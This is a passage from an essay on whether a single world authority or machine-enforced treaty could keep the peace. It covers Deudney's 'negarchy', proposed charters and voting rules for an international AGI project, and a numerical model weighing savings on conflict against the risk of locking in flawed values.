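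Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer propose a remedy that needs no such system in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call it safe if people can be sure of this without predicting how the agents negotiating for them will behave. Suppose North and South let AI systems negotiate for them, and the talks might end in war. They could agree beforehand that the systems will negotiate exactly as they would have without the agreement, but will simulate any war instead of fighting it, and that the loser of the simulation will hand over its resources. The winner gets 100 instead of 80, and the loser is no worse off than after a real defeat.

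A related idea, which Tobias Baumann calls a surrogate goal, could help Bob. He could build an agent that cares as much about a certain $1 note as about his $10,000. If burning the note costs Alice slightly less than pressing the button, she will threaten to burn the note instead. If his agent pays three times out of four, Bob loses $3,250 on average without the surrogate goal and about $750 with it, and Alice also does slightly better with it.

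Bob still pays the $750, so the remedy limits the damage from threats without stopping extortion, and it might encourage extortion by making threats easier to make. It also works only if Alice can confirm that his agent cares about the note. North and South would likewise need to confirm that the loser of a simulated war would give up its resources. Both remedies therefore depend on verification that nobody can yet provide.

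### When the treaty is the ruler

A machine-enforced treaty between two countries would leave other countries independent. A treaty that covered every country and that nobody could break or repeal might be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, like the universal moral code he describes. If it only banned attacks, it would be a borderline case, as Wendt's world state is, but it would still settle who could use force against whom, perhaps permanently.

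Someone also has to decide what the treaty means. If every army in the world obeys those decisions, whoever makes them, whether the members of an arbitration body or the AI, holds much of the power that a world government would. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would spread this power without removing it.

Such a treaty could also make bad terms permanent. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed to divide newly discovered lands outside Europe between them, without asking the people who lived there. France, England and the Netherlands later ignored the division, and Spain and Portugal often broke it themselves. If machines had enforced it, nobody could have ignored or broken it. A machine-enforced treaty today might divide up space, or freeze a ratio of arms that one side accepted only because it was weak at the time.

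MacAskill points out that such treaties need not last indefinitely. The signatories could set an end date, or allow changes that all of them approved. But an end date would bring back the commitment problem. If a treaty were due to expire in 20 years and one side was growing faster, the other would know that it would then face a stronger rival with no obligations, and might prefer to fight on the day the treaty ended. The two sides could prevent this by renewing the treaty ten years early, but at each renewal the faster-growing side could demand better terms.

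## Can a world authority be confined to keeping the peace?

One way to limit the power of whoever interprets a universal treaty is to give the world authority very little to do. It would hold the only major weapons, stop its members from attacking one another, and leave them to decide on taxes, schools, religion and almost everything else. In the earlier example, two powers could both disarm completely if an authority could stop any attack or take more than 35 a year from the attacker, and it could do either without running domestic services such as hospitals.

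### What the job requires

| Function | Why peace depends on it | How it could spread |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Nobody will disarm while a neighbour might be hiding weapons | Ordinary laboratories, factories and data centres can also make weapons |
| A ban on weapons of mass destruction, with enough force to uphold it | One hidden arsenal could defeat every disarmed country | New technology keeps adding to the list of dangerous things |
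| Settling disputes | Members that can't fight over a river need another way to share it | Almost any quarrel might lead to violence |
| Raising money | Inspectors and soldiers need pay | An authority that can tax for one purpose can tax for others |

The authority would not need a common currency, a trade policy, a criminal code or a view on how people should live. If one member ruined its economy or adopted a foolish law, the others could carry on and learn from the mistake.

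A drawback of this restraint is that an authority limited to preventing invasions would have had to stop Vietnam from driving out the Khmer Rouge. The members could let the authority depose such governments itself, but it would then have to judge which governments were bad enough to depose, which is a much larger power.

The danger in the last column of the table is real. The UN Charter gives the Security Council the main responsibility for peace. In September 2001 the Council declared terrorism a threat to peace and ordered every state to make financing it a crime. Few governments objected to the aim, but the Council's fifteen members had in effect written criminal law for the whole world without amending the Charter.

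Waltz worried that a world government would be worth fighting over. A written limit on the authority would reduce that danger only if somebody could enforce it against the strongest force in the world. If the authority spent 0.5 per cent of world output, a fifth of what armies cost now, two equal factions competing for that budget would waste only 0.25 per cent of world output. But a faction that gained control of the only heavy weapons could ignore the charter and take far more.

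### Deudney's union

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in his article *The Philadelphian system* (1995) and his book *Bounding Power* (2007) that a union can restrain its members and its own centre at once. People within reach of one another's violence need a government to protect them, but a government strong enough to do so can also kill them. Deudney cites Locke's remark that a man at the mercy of one ruler with 100,000 soldiers is much worse off than a man at the mercy of 100,000 separate individuals.

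Theorists usually offer a choice between anarchy and hierarchy, in which somebody at the top gives orders. Deudney adds "negarchy", an order in which the members and the centre can block one another. His example is the United States between the constitutional convention in Philadelphia in 1787 and the Civil War. He argues that it was neither a real state, because the centre had no monopoly of legitimate force, nor a system of independent states, because its members had given up too much of their freedom to act.

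In 1788 James Madison estimated that the federal government could support an army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, while the state militias that might resist it had nearly half a million. Congress kept the army far smaller than that. According to the Mises Institute's *Breaking Away*, a libertarian case for smaller states, Congress opposed raising the professional army much above 1,000 men and left militia training to the states. When farmers in western Pennsylvania took up arms against a whiskey tax in 1794, George Washington needed about 13,000 militiamen from four states to put them down. The federal government could defeat one rebellious district with the states' help, but it could not have defeated all the states together.

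A world authority could copy these proportions. If every country cut its military spending to a tenth of its 2025 level, and the authority's force cost 4 per cent of the 2025 world total, the world would spend 86 per cent less on arms. The authority would be stronger than any single country, since the largest spender, the United States, would spend 3.3 per cent of the 2025 total. All the members together would spend 10 per cent, so they could still outspend the authority. The authority would be less secure against an alliance, since the United States and China together would spend 4.5 per cent.

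These proportions matter only if everyone has similar weapons. An authority with the world's only nuclear missiles could defy all its members at once. If it had none, it might be unable to stop a member that built some in secret. A monopoly on major weapons therefore makes peace more secure but also makes the authority harder to restrain.

Deudney favors a limited authority. *The Long View*, Reilly's (2007) review of the book, describes a proposal in which states would give up their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to build them, and the threat to do so would deter attack. A world government with no foreign enemies would then not need a monopoly on force. By Bostrom's definition it would probably not be a singleton, since member states could rearm and defy it. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in 1962 that disarmed countries might race to rearm in a crisis, so such an arrangement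 would be stable only if no country could rearm much faster than the rest.

Reilly also disputes Deudney's premise that modern populations have become impossible to conquer. If guerrillas and passive resistance could defeat any invader, he argues, they could defeat any government too. He points out that many failed states have splendid constitutions. He thinks a republic's checks depend on honest officials and a public able to restrain them, and he finds almost no such public above the national level.

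Reaching such a government is another problem. In a review of *Bounding Power* (2008), Takashi Inoguchi praises the book but asks how the world could get there without the violence and rigid hierarchy that the government is meant to avoid, and who would persuade the nuclear powers to give up their weapons. The American states had no such weapons to surrender in 1787, and they had just fought a war on the same side. Cruz Marquis and Christopher Coyne reject the idea that the early American system could work internationally, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*. Deudney accepts that the Civil War ended the system in America after 74 years.

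### A charter for an AGI project

Recent proposals for developing AGI internationally would also give enormous power to a body with a narrow job. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* proposes a single secure facility with a monopoly on advanced AI and a moratorium everywhere else. MacAskill and Hadshar think the first successful project might become a world government by default, and ask how to design such a project with that in mind. They stress that they consider only this possibility, and that other factors might support different conclusions.

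They want governments in charge because a company's AGI would by default obey its chief executive or board, and company boards are not designed to govern political power. They want several governments so that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. They would admit only democracies at first, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up enough power for a global democracy, and pushing for one might lead it to go ahead alone. They also think a coalition would capture most of the available moral diversity. Replacing one ruler with a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while going from hundreds of millions to the whole world multiplies it by only about ten.

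Votes would be weighted because equal votes for every country would give people in about 100 small countries at least 100 times the voting power of an American. They would also be fixed, so that no country could win control by creating digital citizens. MacAskill and Hadshar admit that these two aims conflict. If two countries began with equal populations and equal votes, and one doubled its population every ten years, after a century its citizens would each have about a thousandth of the voting power of a citizen of the other. This is one reason they want the first charter to expire. They also expect that people with more time to think, and AGI to help them, will design a better government. The promises they propose making to outsiders are meant to reassure countries that might otherwise steal the AI, skip safety work to catch up, or bomb the data centres.

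The forum reader who called democratic institutions untested against such power thinks that officials who controlled the AGI would probably use it for their own benefit, just as a company's owners would. He would instead train AI on small computers owned by many people. He asks who would choose a central system's goals and how anyone would check that it had been given them, which are good questions for any version of the project. But his remedy would make it much harder to keep dangerous AI out of anyone's hands, which is the main reason for having a common authority.

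In January 2026 Forethought also published a more detailed plan by MacAskill, with a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban any large training run that the project hadn't approved. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. Countries that agreed not to train such systems themselves would get a share of the profits, access to some of the AI, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all trade related to AI.

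Votes would depend on investment. The United States would have 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. The plan reserves 10 per cent for countries in good standing and offers the remaining 23 per cent to other investors, though companies could not vote. The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions alone, which MacAskill accepts in order to get it to join. Major decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders.

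Without the second condition, the United States might be able to pass major decisions alone. If companies bought all of the 23 per cent, countries would hold only 77 per cent, and the American 52 would be just over two thirds of that. If the project counted only voting shares, the United States could then pass any major decision unless enough other founders objected. Yet the draft treaty leaves out the second condition and requires only two thirds of the votes, even for amending the treaty itself. The omission is easy to correct, and MacAskill expects many of his details to be wrong, but it shows how a small gap in a treaty can remove the main limit on the strongest member.

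The plan also includes physical checks. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have switches to shut all of them down. If feasible, the project would also encrypt the AI and divide it between the founders, so that unlocking it would require two thirds of them. These checks are better than a promise because they don't depend on the American government choosing to obey. But someone has to unlock the AI to run it, and a member that secretly copied it then would no longer need the others. Another note in the Forethought series suggests limiting the kinds of AI the project develops, and MacAskill's plan would likewise favour helpful abilities over dangerous ones.

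Under Forethought's proposal for a global convention, the United States would pause its most advanced AI work for a month once AI passed agreed thresholds, and would invite other countries to draft treaties on the problems to come. This would give those countries a say before any authority existed, while they still had something to bargain with. Forethought acknowledges doubts about whether enforcement and the technical details would work, and a month is very little time to settle them.

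### Who would enforce the limits?

The United States shows how far limited powers can grow. The federal government spent about 2 per cent of national output in the 1850s and spends more than 20 per cent now. In 1942 the Supreme Court decided that the power to regulate trade between states let Congress limit how much wheat an Ohio farmer grew, even if he fed it to his own animals. Deudney traces the growth of presidential power mainly to competition with other countries, which a world authority wouldn't face. That is a fair reason to expect its powers to grow more slowly, but it could still claim emergency powers to deal with rebellions, pandemics and dangerous inventions.

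A right to leave protects members only if the central authority can't stop them or chooses not to. The Soviet constitution guaranteed every republic the right to secede, but when Lithuania declared independence in 1990, Moscow cut off its oil, and in January 1991 Soviet troops killed 14 civilians in Vilnius. Britain left the European Union in 2020 without fear of attack because the Union has no army to send. A world authority with the only heavy weapons would be in Moscow's position. It would also have a better reason than Moscow had to stop members from leaving, since a member that left and rearmed would endanger everyone. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Members could safely be allowed to leave everything except the weapons ban, but that ban is what gives the authority its power. The draft treaty for the AGI project has no clause on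 leaving.

Dividing military command lets members enforce the limits on a central authority themselves, but it can make an army useless. The delegates to the Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia considered having two executives, like Rome's two consuls, and decided against it partly because a divided Roman command had led to disaster against Hannibal at Cannae. They left the militias to the states instead. In the War of 1812, the governors of Massachusetts and Connecticut refused to put their militias under federal command, which complicated the war effort but showed that states could check federal power in practice.

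It didn't survive. The Tenth Amendment Center, which campaigns for states' rights, points out that the National Guard has largely absorbed the militias since the First World War. In 1986 Congress barred governors from keeping their Guard units home from foreign training merely because they disliked the mission. The governor of Minnesota sued, and in 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously. By then the states depended on a federal court to protect their control over soldiers the federal government paid. The divided keys in MacAskill's plan would avoid this dependence as long as no member could build or run the AI without the others.

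An expiry date works best when the centre automatically loses something if nobody renews its powers. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. In 1877 the House of Representatives refused to pay for the army without limits on its use in the South, and soldiers went unpaid from July until November. The next year Congress barred the army from most police work. The safeguard worked as intended, but it mainly benefited white Southern politicians who were taking the vote away from Black citizens.

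An expiry date on an authority's powers does little to limit them if the authority controls the vote on renewal. The law that let Hitler's cabinet legislate without parliament was due to lapse after four years. By 1937 the Nazis had banned every other party, and the parliament they controlled renewed the law.

MacAskill models his project on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which is a more hopeful example. It began in 1964 under an interim agreement that gave the United States about 61 per cent of the shares. The permanent agreement of 1973 capped any member's vote at 40 per cent. The Americans still needed the other members when they renegotiated, because a satellite link needs a ground station at both ends. The draft AGI treaty would require a permanent agreement within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. But by then the country with most of the machines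 might not need the other members, and the draft sets no penalty for missing the date.

Protecting differences between members is hardest of all, because members can lose their independence without anyone breaking a rule. State legislatures originally chose American senators, and some also told them how to vote. *The Philadelphian system* explains that this control failed as national parties formed and senators became loyal to them instead. Slave states and free states also kept a balance in the Senate for decades by joining the Union in pairs. When Minnesota and Oregon, both free, joined in 1858 and 1859, Southern politicians saw that they could no longer protect slavery by balancing the Senate. Members of a world authority could lose their independence in the same way if, as discussed earlier, like-minded candidates won elections in many countries at around the same time.

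Such rules may also protect cruel differences between members. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school in Little Rock. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard, sent in paratroopers, and ordered both to protect the students. An authority confined to keeping the peace between its members could not have intervened.

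## When do the savings outweigh the risk of locking in flawed values?

If the limits on a world authority failed permanently, the world could be left with values that nobody was able to change. A small model shows how much of this risk the savings could justify. Its numbers are invented, because nobody has measured most of them.

Rivals waste a share d of all resources on conflict, and agreements recover a part r of that waste, so they have 1 − (1 − r)d left to use. A single order spends a share c on running itself and can use the other 1 − c. Let vD be the average value that a divided world gets from each unit of resources it uses, and vU the same for a united one. Unification comes out ahead if

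(1 − c)vU > (1 − (1 − r)d)vD

If c, the share spent on policing, is 2 per cent, as in the opening example, a single order uses 98 units out of 100. Rivals who waste 10 per cent and recover half of it by treaty use 95. Unification also adds a risk p that the world locks in flawed values, under which each unit is worth only a tenth as much. On average, a unit is then worth 1 − 0.9p times what it would be worth in a divided world. The two arrangements are equal in value when 98 × (1 − 0.9p) = 95, so p is about 3.4 per cent.

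| Assumptions about the rivals | Units they use, out of 100 | Added lock-in risk that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|
| They waste 10% and agreements recover half | 95 | 3.4% |
| They waste 50% and agreements recover nothing | 50 | 54% |
| They waste 10%, agreements recover half, and there is a 5% chance that their wars end civilisation | 90.25 on average | 8.8% |

A 5 per cent chance of a war that ends civilisation more than doubles the risk of flawed values worth taking, so the danger of such a war can easily matter more than the cost of arms. But the last row assumes that unification removes this danger and can be achieved without risking such a war. If creating the single order also had a 5 per cent chance of ending civilisation, the threshold would fall back to 3.4 per cent.

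The threshold also depends on how bad the flawed order is. Under the first row's assumptions, the threshold is 6.1 per cent if a flawed order is worth half as much as a good one, 3.1 per cent if it is worth nothing, and 1.5 per cent if it does as much harm as a good one does good.

At today's level of arms spending, the threshold is even lower. Rivals spend 2.5 per cent of output on arms, and by the earlier estimates agreements could save between 0.2 and 1.2 per cent of output. If a world authority cost 0.5 per cent of output to run, an added lock-in risk of between 0.9 and 2 per cent would cancel its advantage. If it cost 2 per cent, the threshold would be about 0.3 per cent at best. At worst, the authority would be worse than agreements even with no added risk, because agreements would save more.

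Bryan Caplan guessed that a united world would have a 25 per cent chance of falling under a totalitarian government for at least a thousand years. If unification added that much risk, and the tyranny lasted for ever, uniting would be worthwhile only if rivals would otherwise waste about 24 per cent of everything, even after making what agreements they could. A tyranny that ended after a thousand years would do far less harm than a permanent one, so the 24 per cent threshold is probably too high.

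The risk in the model is the added risk from unification, since a divided world can also get stuck with flawed values. If a divided world had a 20 per cent chance of doing so, a single order in the first row's case would break even if its own chance were 22.8 per cent. If competition tended to spread the worst values, unification might lower the risk, and it would then be better than division even if it saved nothing.

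### One ruler drawn at random

A simple argument suggests that unification might add no risk, in which case the thresholds would not matter. Suppose ten equal powers with different values each control a tenth of the world, and let v be the average worth of a unit of resources in their hands. The world's expected value is then v. If a lottery gives one of the ten everything, the expected value is still v. The same is true for any number of equal powers, even if their values resemble one another, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on whether its parts are independent.

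If value is proportional to resources and the ruler comes from the same pool as the rivals, vU equals vD. Concentrating power then does not lower the expected value, so unification has the higher expected value if it saves anything. With the first row's numbers, unification yields 98 units, compared with 95 without it.

Having ten powers rather than one changes only the spread of outcomes, making it much less likely that the whole world is badly governed. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that not knowing who will win an election doesn't mean that all the candidates will share power. Similarly, someone who can't predict which values will prevail may imagine a varied future, when the real prospect is that a single set will win out.

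Anyone who thinks division is better on average must therefore reject some part of this argument. The contest for supreme power might favour worse rulers than ordinary contests for power do. Independent powers might improve one another's values, which nobody could do for a single ruler. They might also trade, so that resources go to whoever cares most about using them well. Or value might not be proportional to resources.

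### Who wins the top post?

A small bias toward cruel winners would cancel a small saving. Suppose one contender in ten is cruel, and a world under a cruel ruler is worth a tenth as much as one under a decent ruler. If a cruel contender were 1.4 times as likely to win as a decent one, the 3-unit saving in the first row would be gone. If it were twice as likely, so would the saving in the row with the civilisation-ending war. Where rivals waste half of everything, a cruel contender would have to be 13 times as likely to win to cancel the saving.

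There is little evidence of how large the bias is. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson 2025), a self-described rough note, argues that people in general fall far short of their own moral standards. Like MacAskill, Davidson expects someone who had seized the world to be unusually narcissistic and psychopathic. This is plausible reasoning about the kind of person who would try, but the note gives no data on how conquerors compare with the leaders they defeat. MacAskill (2025) makes a weaker claim in *Better Futures*, a collection of essays on the long-run future. He sees no reason why people with correct moral views would be more likely than others to win a contest of force. That would make conquest an ordinary draw from the pool, which is enough for the lottery argument.

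Leaders of independent states have also won contests, some of them violent, so only the extra bias in selecting the leaders of a unified order counts against unification. That bias depends on how unification happens. Coups and conquests favor ruthless leaders, but a treaty need not. MacAskill and Hadshar's coalition of democracies would leave out the most authoritarian governments, so its values might be better than the world average. In that case vU would start above vD, and unification could be better even if running the single order used more resources than the rivals wasted. Bad selection is therefore a strong objection to unification by force but a weak one to unification by agreement, though the problem returns whenever someone fights for control of an existing authority.

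### How hard is it to get values right?

Good influences on a ruler matter more if good values are hard to find. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that good values are very hard to find. They define the "best feasible future" as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, and call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half that value. A future meets this threshold if getting it for certain is at least as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

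Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and almost freely, without war or environmental damage. Many people would call that close to perfect, but the paper gives several ways in which it could miss most of what was possible. If more flourishing lives make the world better, a galaxy full of them could be worth billions of times as much as one solar system. If digital minds matter morally, a society might do great wrong by owning them like software, but if it gave them all the vote, it might soon lose whatever was valuable about human control. The inhabitants of such worlds might be content and never notice the mistake.

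They illustrate the difficulty with a model in which a future's value is the product of several factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03. One in a thousand reaches 0.48, and only about 1.5 per cent reach half that. A future can do well on four factors and still lose nearly all its value because of the fifth. The model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing, because its scores can't be negative.

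A narrow target makes vU and vD both small without changing their ratio, so it doesn't by itself favour division. If a ruler picked at random scores 0.03 on average, ten rulers with a tenth of the world each will also average 0.03. A narrow target can even make lock-in less harmful. Lock-in is a loss only if something better would otherwise have happened, so a single order stuck at a tenth of the best possible value loses nothing if a divided world would also have reached only a tenth.

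A narrow target makes improving values more important. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought reports that MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it might be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent. If it is 10 per cent, raising it to 11 would be worth as much as ending a permanent waste of 9 per cent of all resources. MacAskill says that going from 10 to 12.5 per cent would be as good as removing a one-in-five risk of extinction. If he is right, a small difference in how well an order corrects its mistakes matters more than most of the possible savings.

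### Rivals as critics

Independent powers might help one another correct mistakes. If each of ten powers has its own five random factors, the best power will typically score about 0.12, nearly four times the average. If the other nine recognised its success and copied it, the whole world would do about four times as well as under a ruler picked at random, a larger gain than any saving on arms could bring.

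Copying works only if people can tell which society is best, and the flaws that Moorhouse and MacAskill worry about are ones that nobody notices. But division may be better even if rivals correct only a few of their mistakes. Suppose that any power has a one-in-five chance of flawed values, which are worth a tenth as much as good ones, and that a single order never corrects them. With the first row's savings, division is better once the rivals correct about one in seven of their mistakes. If there is also a 5 per cent chance that their wars end civilisation, they have to correct about two in five. If they waste half of everything, a single order is better even if the rivals correct every mistake.

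These figures assume that countries influence one another for the better. The abolition of slavery is the best example, but Forethought gives reasons for caution about it and similar cases. People have mostly learned their standards from the societies that won, so they are bound to see the winners' values as progress. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be much more authoritarian. People also conform to pressure whether or not it is right. In 1890, after a long campaign against polygamy by the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. If outside pressure pushes values towards whatever the strong believe, losing that pressure does no harm on average.

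The Mormon case also shows that pressure can come from within a single country, from critics without an army of their own. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* describes a dictator surrounded by people who depend on him, none of whom will argue forcefully that his values are wrong. Powerful people who disagree as equals might do so, and the essay gives a rough estimate that most of this benefit comes from going from one powerholder to somewhere between ten and a hundred. Increasing the number further, up to about 10,000, might help by including people with rare moral views who would develop the best case for them. These benefits disappear if the powerful keep to their own circles and talk only to AI systems that flatter them.

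Those numbers refer to people with power, not countries. A world federation with a thousand independent legislators could have far more debate than ten dictatorships. But it would have no outsiders who could keep arguing after its government had silenced everyone inside, and nobody knows how much of the world's moral progress has depended on such outsiders.

### Trading with people who want something else

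Even people who never change their minds may be able to trade. EA Forum's *Moral trade* gives the example of Greg, who cares more about animals than about poverty, and Paul, who has the opposite priorities. If Paul becomes a vegetarian in return for Greg's donations to the poor, both think the world has improved.

Such trades could happen on an enormous scale in space. Forethought imagines a majority who want a pleasant, recognisably human society and a small minority who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave the minority every other reachable galaxy, and each group would get almost everything it wanted. A single ruler from the majority would have no reason to fill the other galaxies with anyone else's idea of a good life, and one from the minority might turn the Milky Way into something the majority hated.

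*The value of moral diversity* turns this into a model, which it credits to MacAskill. Powerholders bid for distant galaxies, though most don't want any. A few devoted altruists would spend nearly everything on the best possible use of the galaxies, and a few competitors want them for something incompatible. The value of the future is the share that the altruists get. If one person in 10,000 is a devoted altruist and another one in 10,000 is a competitor, the altruists' expected share is half the chance that the powerholders include at least one person of either kind.

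| Number of powerholders | Expected share of distant galaxies used well |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% |
| 100,000 or more | 50% |

Up to about 10,000 people, each added powerholder raises the chance of including an altruist. Beyond that, adding more people only makes the result more predictable, as in the lottery argument. No saving on arms could make up for losing a gain from 0.01 to 50 per cent. But Forethought's estimates of the proportion of altruists range from one person in four to one in a million, and it says its final numbers are very sensitive to such guesses. If more than a tenth of powerholders were competitors, having a few altruists among them would hardly help.

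As with critics, the number of states matters less than the number of people with a say. On this model, ten dictators who each controlled a tenth of the world would use about 0.1 per cent of the galaxies well, while a world republic with 100,000 or more equal shareholders would reach the maximum. MacAskill and Hadshar likewise argued that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters captures most of the available variety. A single order loses the gains from trade only if it concentrates power internally or if a majority forbids what a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare such prohibitions with present bans on most recreational drugs. A world majority could make a ban universal, whereas in a divided world the minority might be able to move somewhere without one.

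One government would sometimes trade better than many powers. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers things that nearly everyone values a little for moral reasons but hardly anyone will pay for alone, such as thriving new civilisations in distant galaxies. In its example, ten billion people share $100 trillion. Once their basic comforts are covered, each person values private projects, such as simulated copies of themselves, five billion times as much as the shared good.

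If one person owned everything, he would spend $400 on comforts, the rest on copies of himself, and nothing on the shared good. Ten billion separate owners would spend $4 trillion on comforts, $96 trillion on copies, and nothing on the shared good. But if they all agreed to contribute, each dollar a person gave up would bring ten billion dollars to the shared good, and they would spend $99 trillion on it. With fewer than five billion people, the bargain would fail, because each would still prefer copies of himself.

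Such a bargain needs enforcement because everyone would like the others to pay. A contract that takes effect only if everybody signs fails if one person refuses, and if it needs only 90 per cent to sign, each person has a reason to leave it to the rest. Forethought concludes that governments with the power to tax are the best available method, and recommends wide power-sharing under one government or a fairly small number of them. This counts against both a dictator and a world of millions of independent colonies. The need to fund shared goods is also a reason for unification that the model's d leaves out, since failing to fund them isn't conflict waste.

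How much goes to a shared good under each arrangement depends on what people want. Suppose 100 people have 1,000 units in total, and each needs 1 unit for himself and wouldn't give it up for the shared good even in a joint deal. They will spend 900 on the shared good. A dictator with the same tastes would keep 1 unit and spend 999. People who always give the same fraction of their income, whatever it buys, would give the same amount under any arrangement.

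Trade between people with different moral views also has limits. If two groups both want to devote every available galaxy to worship, but of different gods, they have little to offer each other. Threats can spoil the gains, since people who can bargain can also extort. Tomasik, who writes for people whose main aim is to reduce suffering, still recommends compromise and lists global governance as one way to encourage it.

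### When value is not proportional to resources

The lottery argument relies on the assumption that twice the resources have twice the value. People who think a few galaxies would be plenty should reject it, as should people who think one terrible power can spoil everything. The table shows how much the choice matters. Each authority, whether it rules the world or a tenth of it, independently has a 20 per cent chance of doing good, a 10 per cent chance of doing harm and a 70 per cent chance of achieving nothing. A whole world of good scores 1, and a whole world of harm scores −1 unless the row gives harm more weight. The table leaves out the cost of conflict.

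| Ethical view | One authority | Ten powers |
|---|---|---|
| Good and harm both grow in proportion to resources | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The same, but harm counts ten times as much | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| A tenth of the world's resources can achieve all the good that matters, but harm grows in proportion | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| A tenth of the resources can achieve all the good that matters, and all the harm | 0.10 | 0.24 |
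| One harmful power anywhere destroys everything, leaving zero | 0.20 | 0.08 |

If there is a limit to how much good can be achieved, dividing the world is much better, because there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one of ten powers will reach that limit. The saving on arms also stops mattering, since rivals who wasted half of everything could still reach the limit. A single order would then be worth creating only to prevent a war that ended civilisation. If the chance of such a war were 5 per cent, a lock-in risk of 5.6 per cent would cancel the benefit, instead of 8.8 per cent.

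The last row favours unity because with ten powers, there are ten chances that one causes a disaster. *The value of moral diversity* adds such "destroyers" to its model of altruists and finds that adding powerholders helps only up to about 10,000. The paper considers it rather unlikely that one actor could destroy so much, because the others would probably see the danger coming and demand guarantees.

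Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that many people should adopt a view with a low ceiling on value. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which may contain a vast number of alien civilisations, anything humans do adds only a tiny amount to the total, so value is again roughly proportional to resources. A ceiling on humanity's own contribution avoids this, but it has odd results. If good and harm cancel before the ceiling applies, a future with a million galaxies of suffering, a million of happiness and one pleasant solar system would be nearly perfect. If they don't cancel, a single star system's worth of harm among all the reachable stars could keep the future from being mostly great.

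On that last view, preventing harm matters far more than saving resources. A united world might prevent harm better, because one authority could forbid cruelty everywhere, but it might do much worse if that authority were itself cruel.

In the second row of the table, the average unit of resources does more harm than good, so using more of them makes the world worse. A single order that used 98 units would score −78 on this scale, and rivals who used 95 would score −76. The rivals' waste would therefore slightly improve the outcome, unless the conflict itself caused more suffering than it prevented. MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve between four and ten times the weight of good ones. At four times, fewer than one in twenty authorities could be harmful if this pool were to have a positive average, and at ten times, fewer than one in fifty. He expects harm to be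 less common than missed opportunities for good, but he is far from certain of his conclusion that increasing the good usually deserves priority.

People who are unsure which of these views is right can't simply average them, because the views have no common unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, with the rest split between the best future and extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of dystopia. An order that staked everything on one set of values would resemble the ambitious plan. Depending on how three ethical views are put on the same scale, that plan can come out far worse than extinction, slightly worse than the cautious plan or much better than the cautious plan. Moorhouse and MacAskill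 think the more plausible methods give the most weight to views that set no upper limit on value, at least when every option is better than extinction. On those views, a permanent saving of a few per cent matters a great deal, and so does the difference between good values and nearly good ones.

Some critics reject this way of reasoning altogether. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, written against an earlier book by MacAskill, objects that his approach reduces people, animals and the natural world to calculations about maximising value. His later essays in *Better Futures* partly meet this objection, since he writes that good outcomes are only one part of morality and that nobody has to pursue them by every possible means. The break-even model leaves out the rest of morality. It gives the same answer whether a world authority began with a vote or a massacre, as long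 as its eventual values were the same, but many people would refuse to unite the world by force however much it saved.
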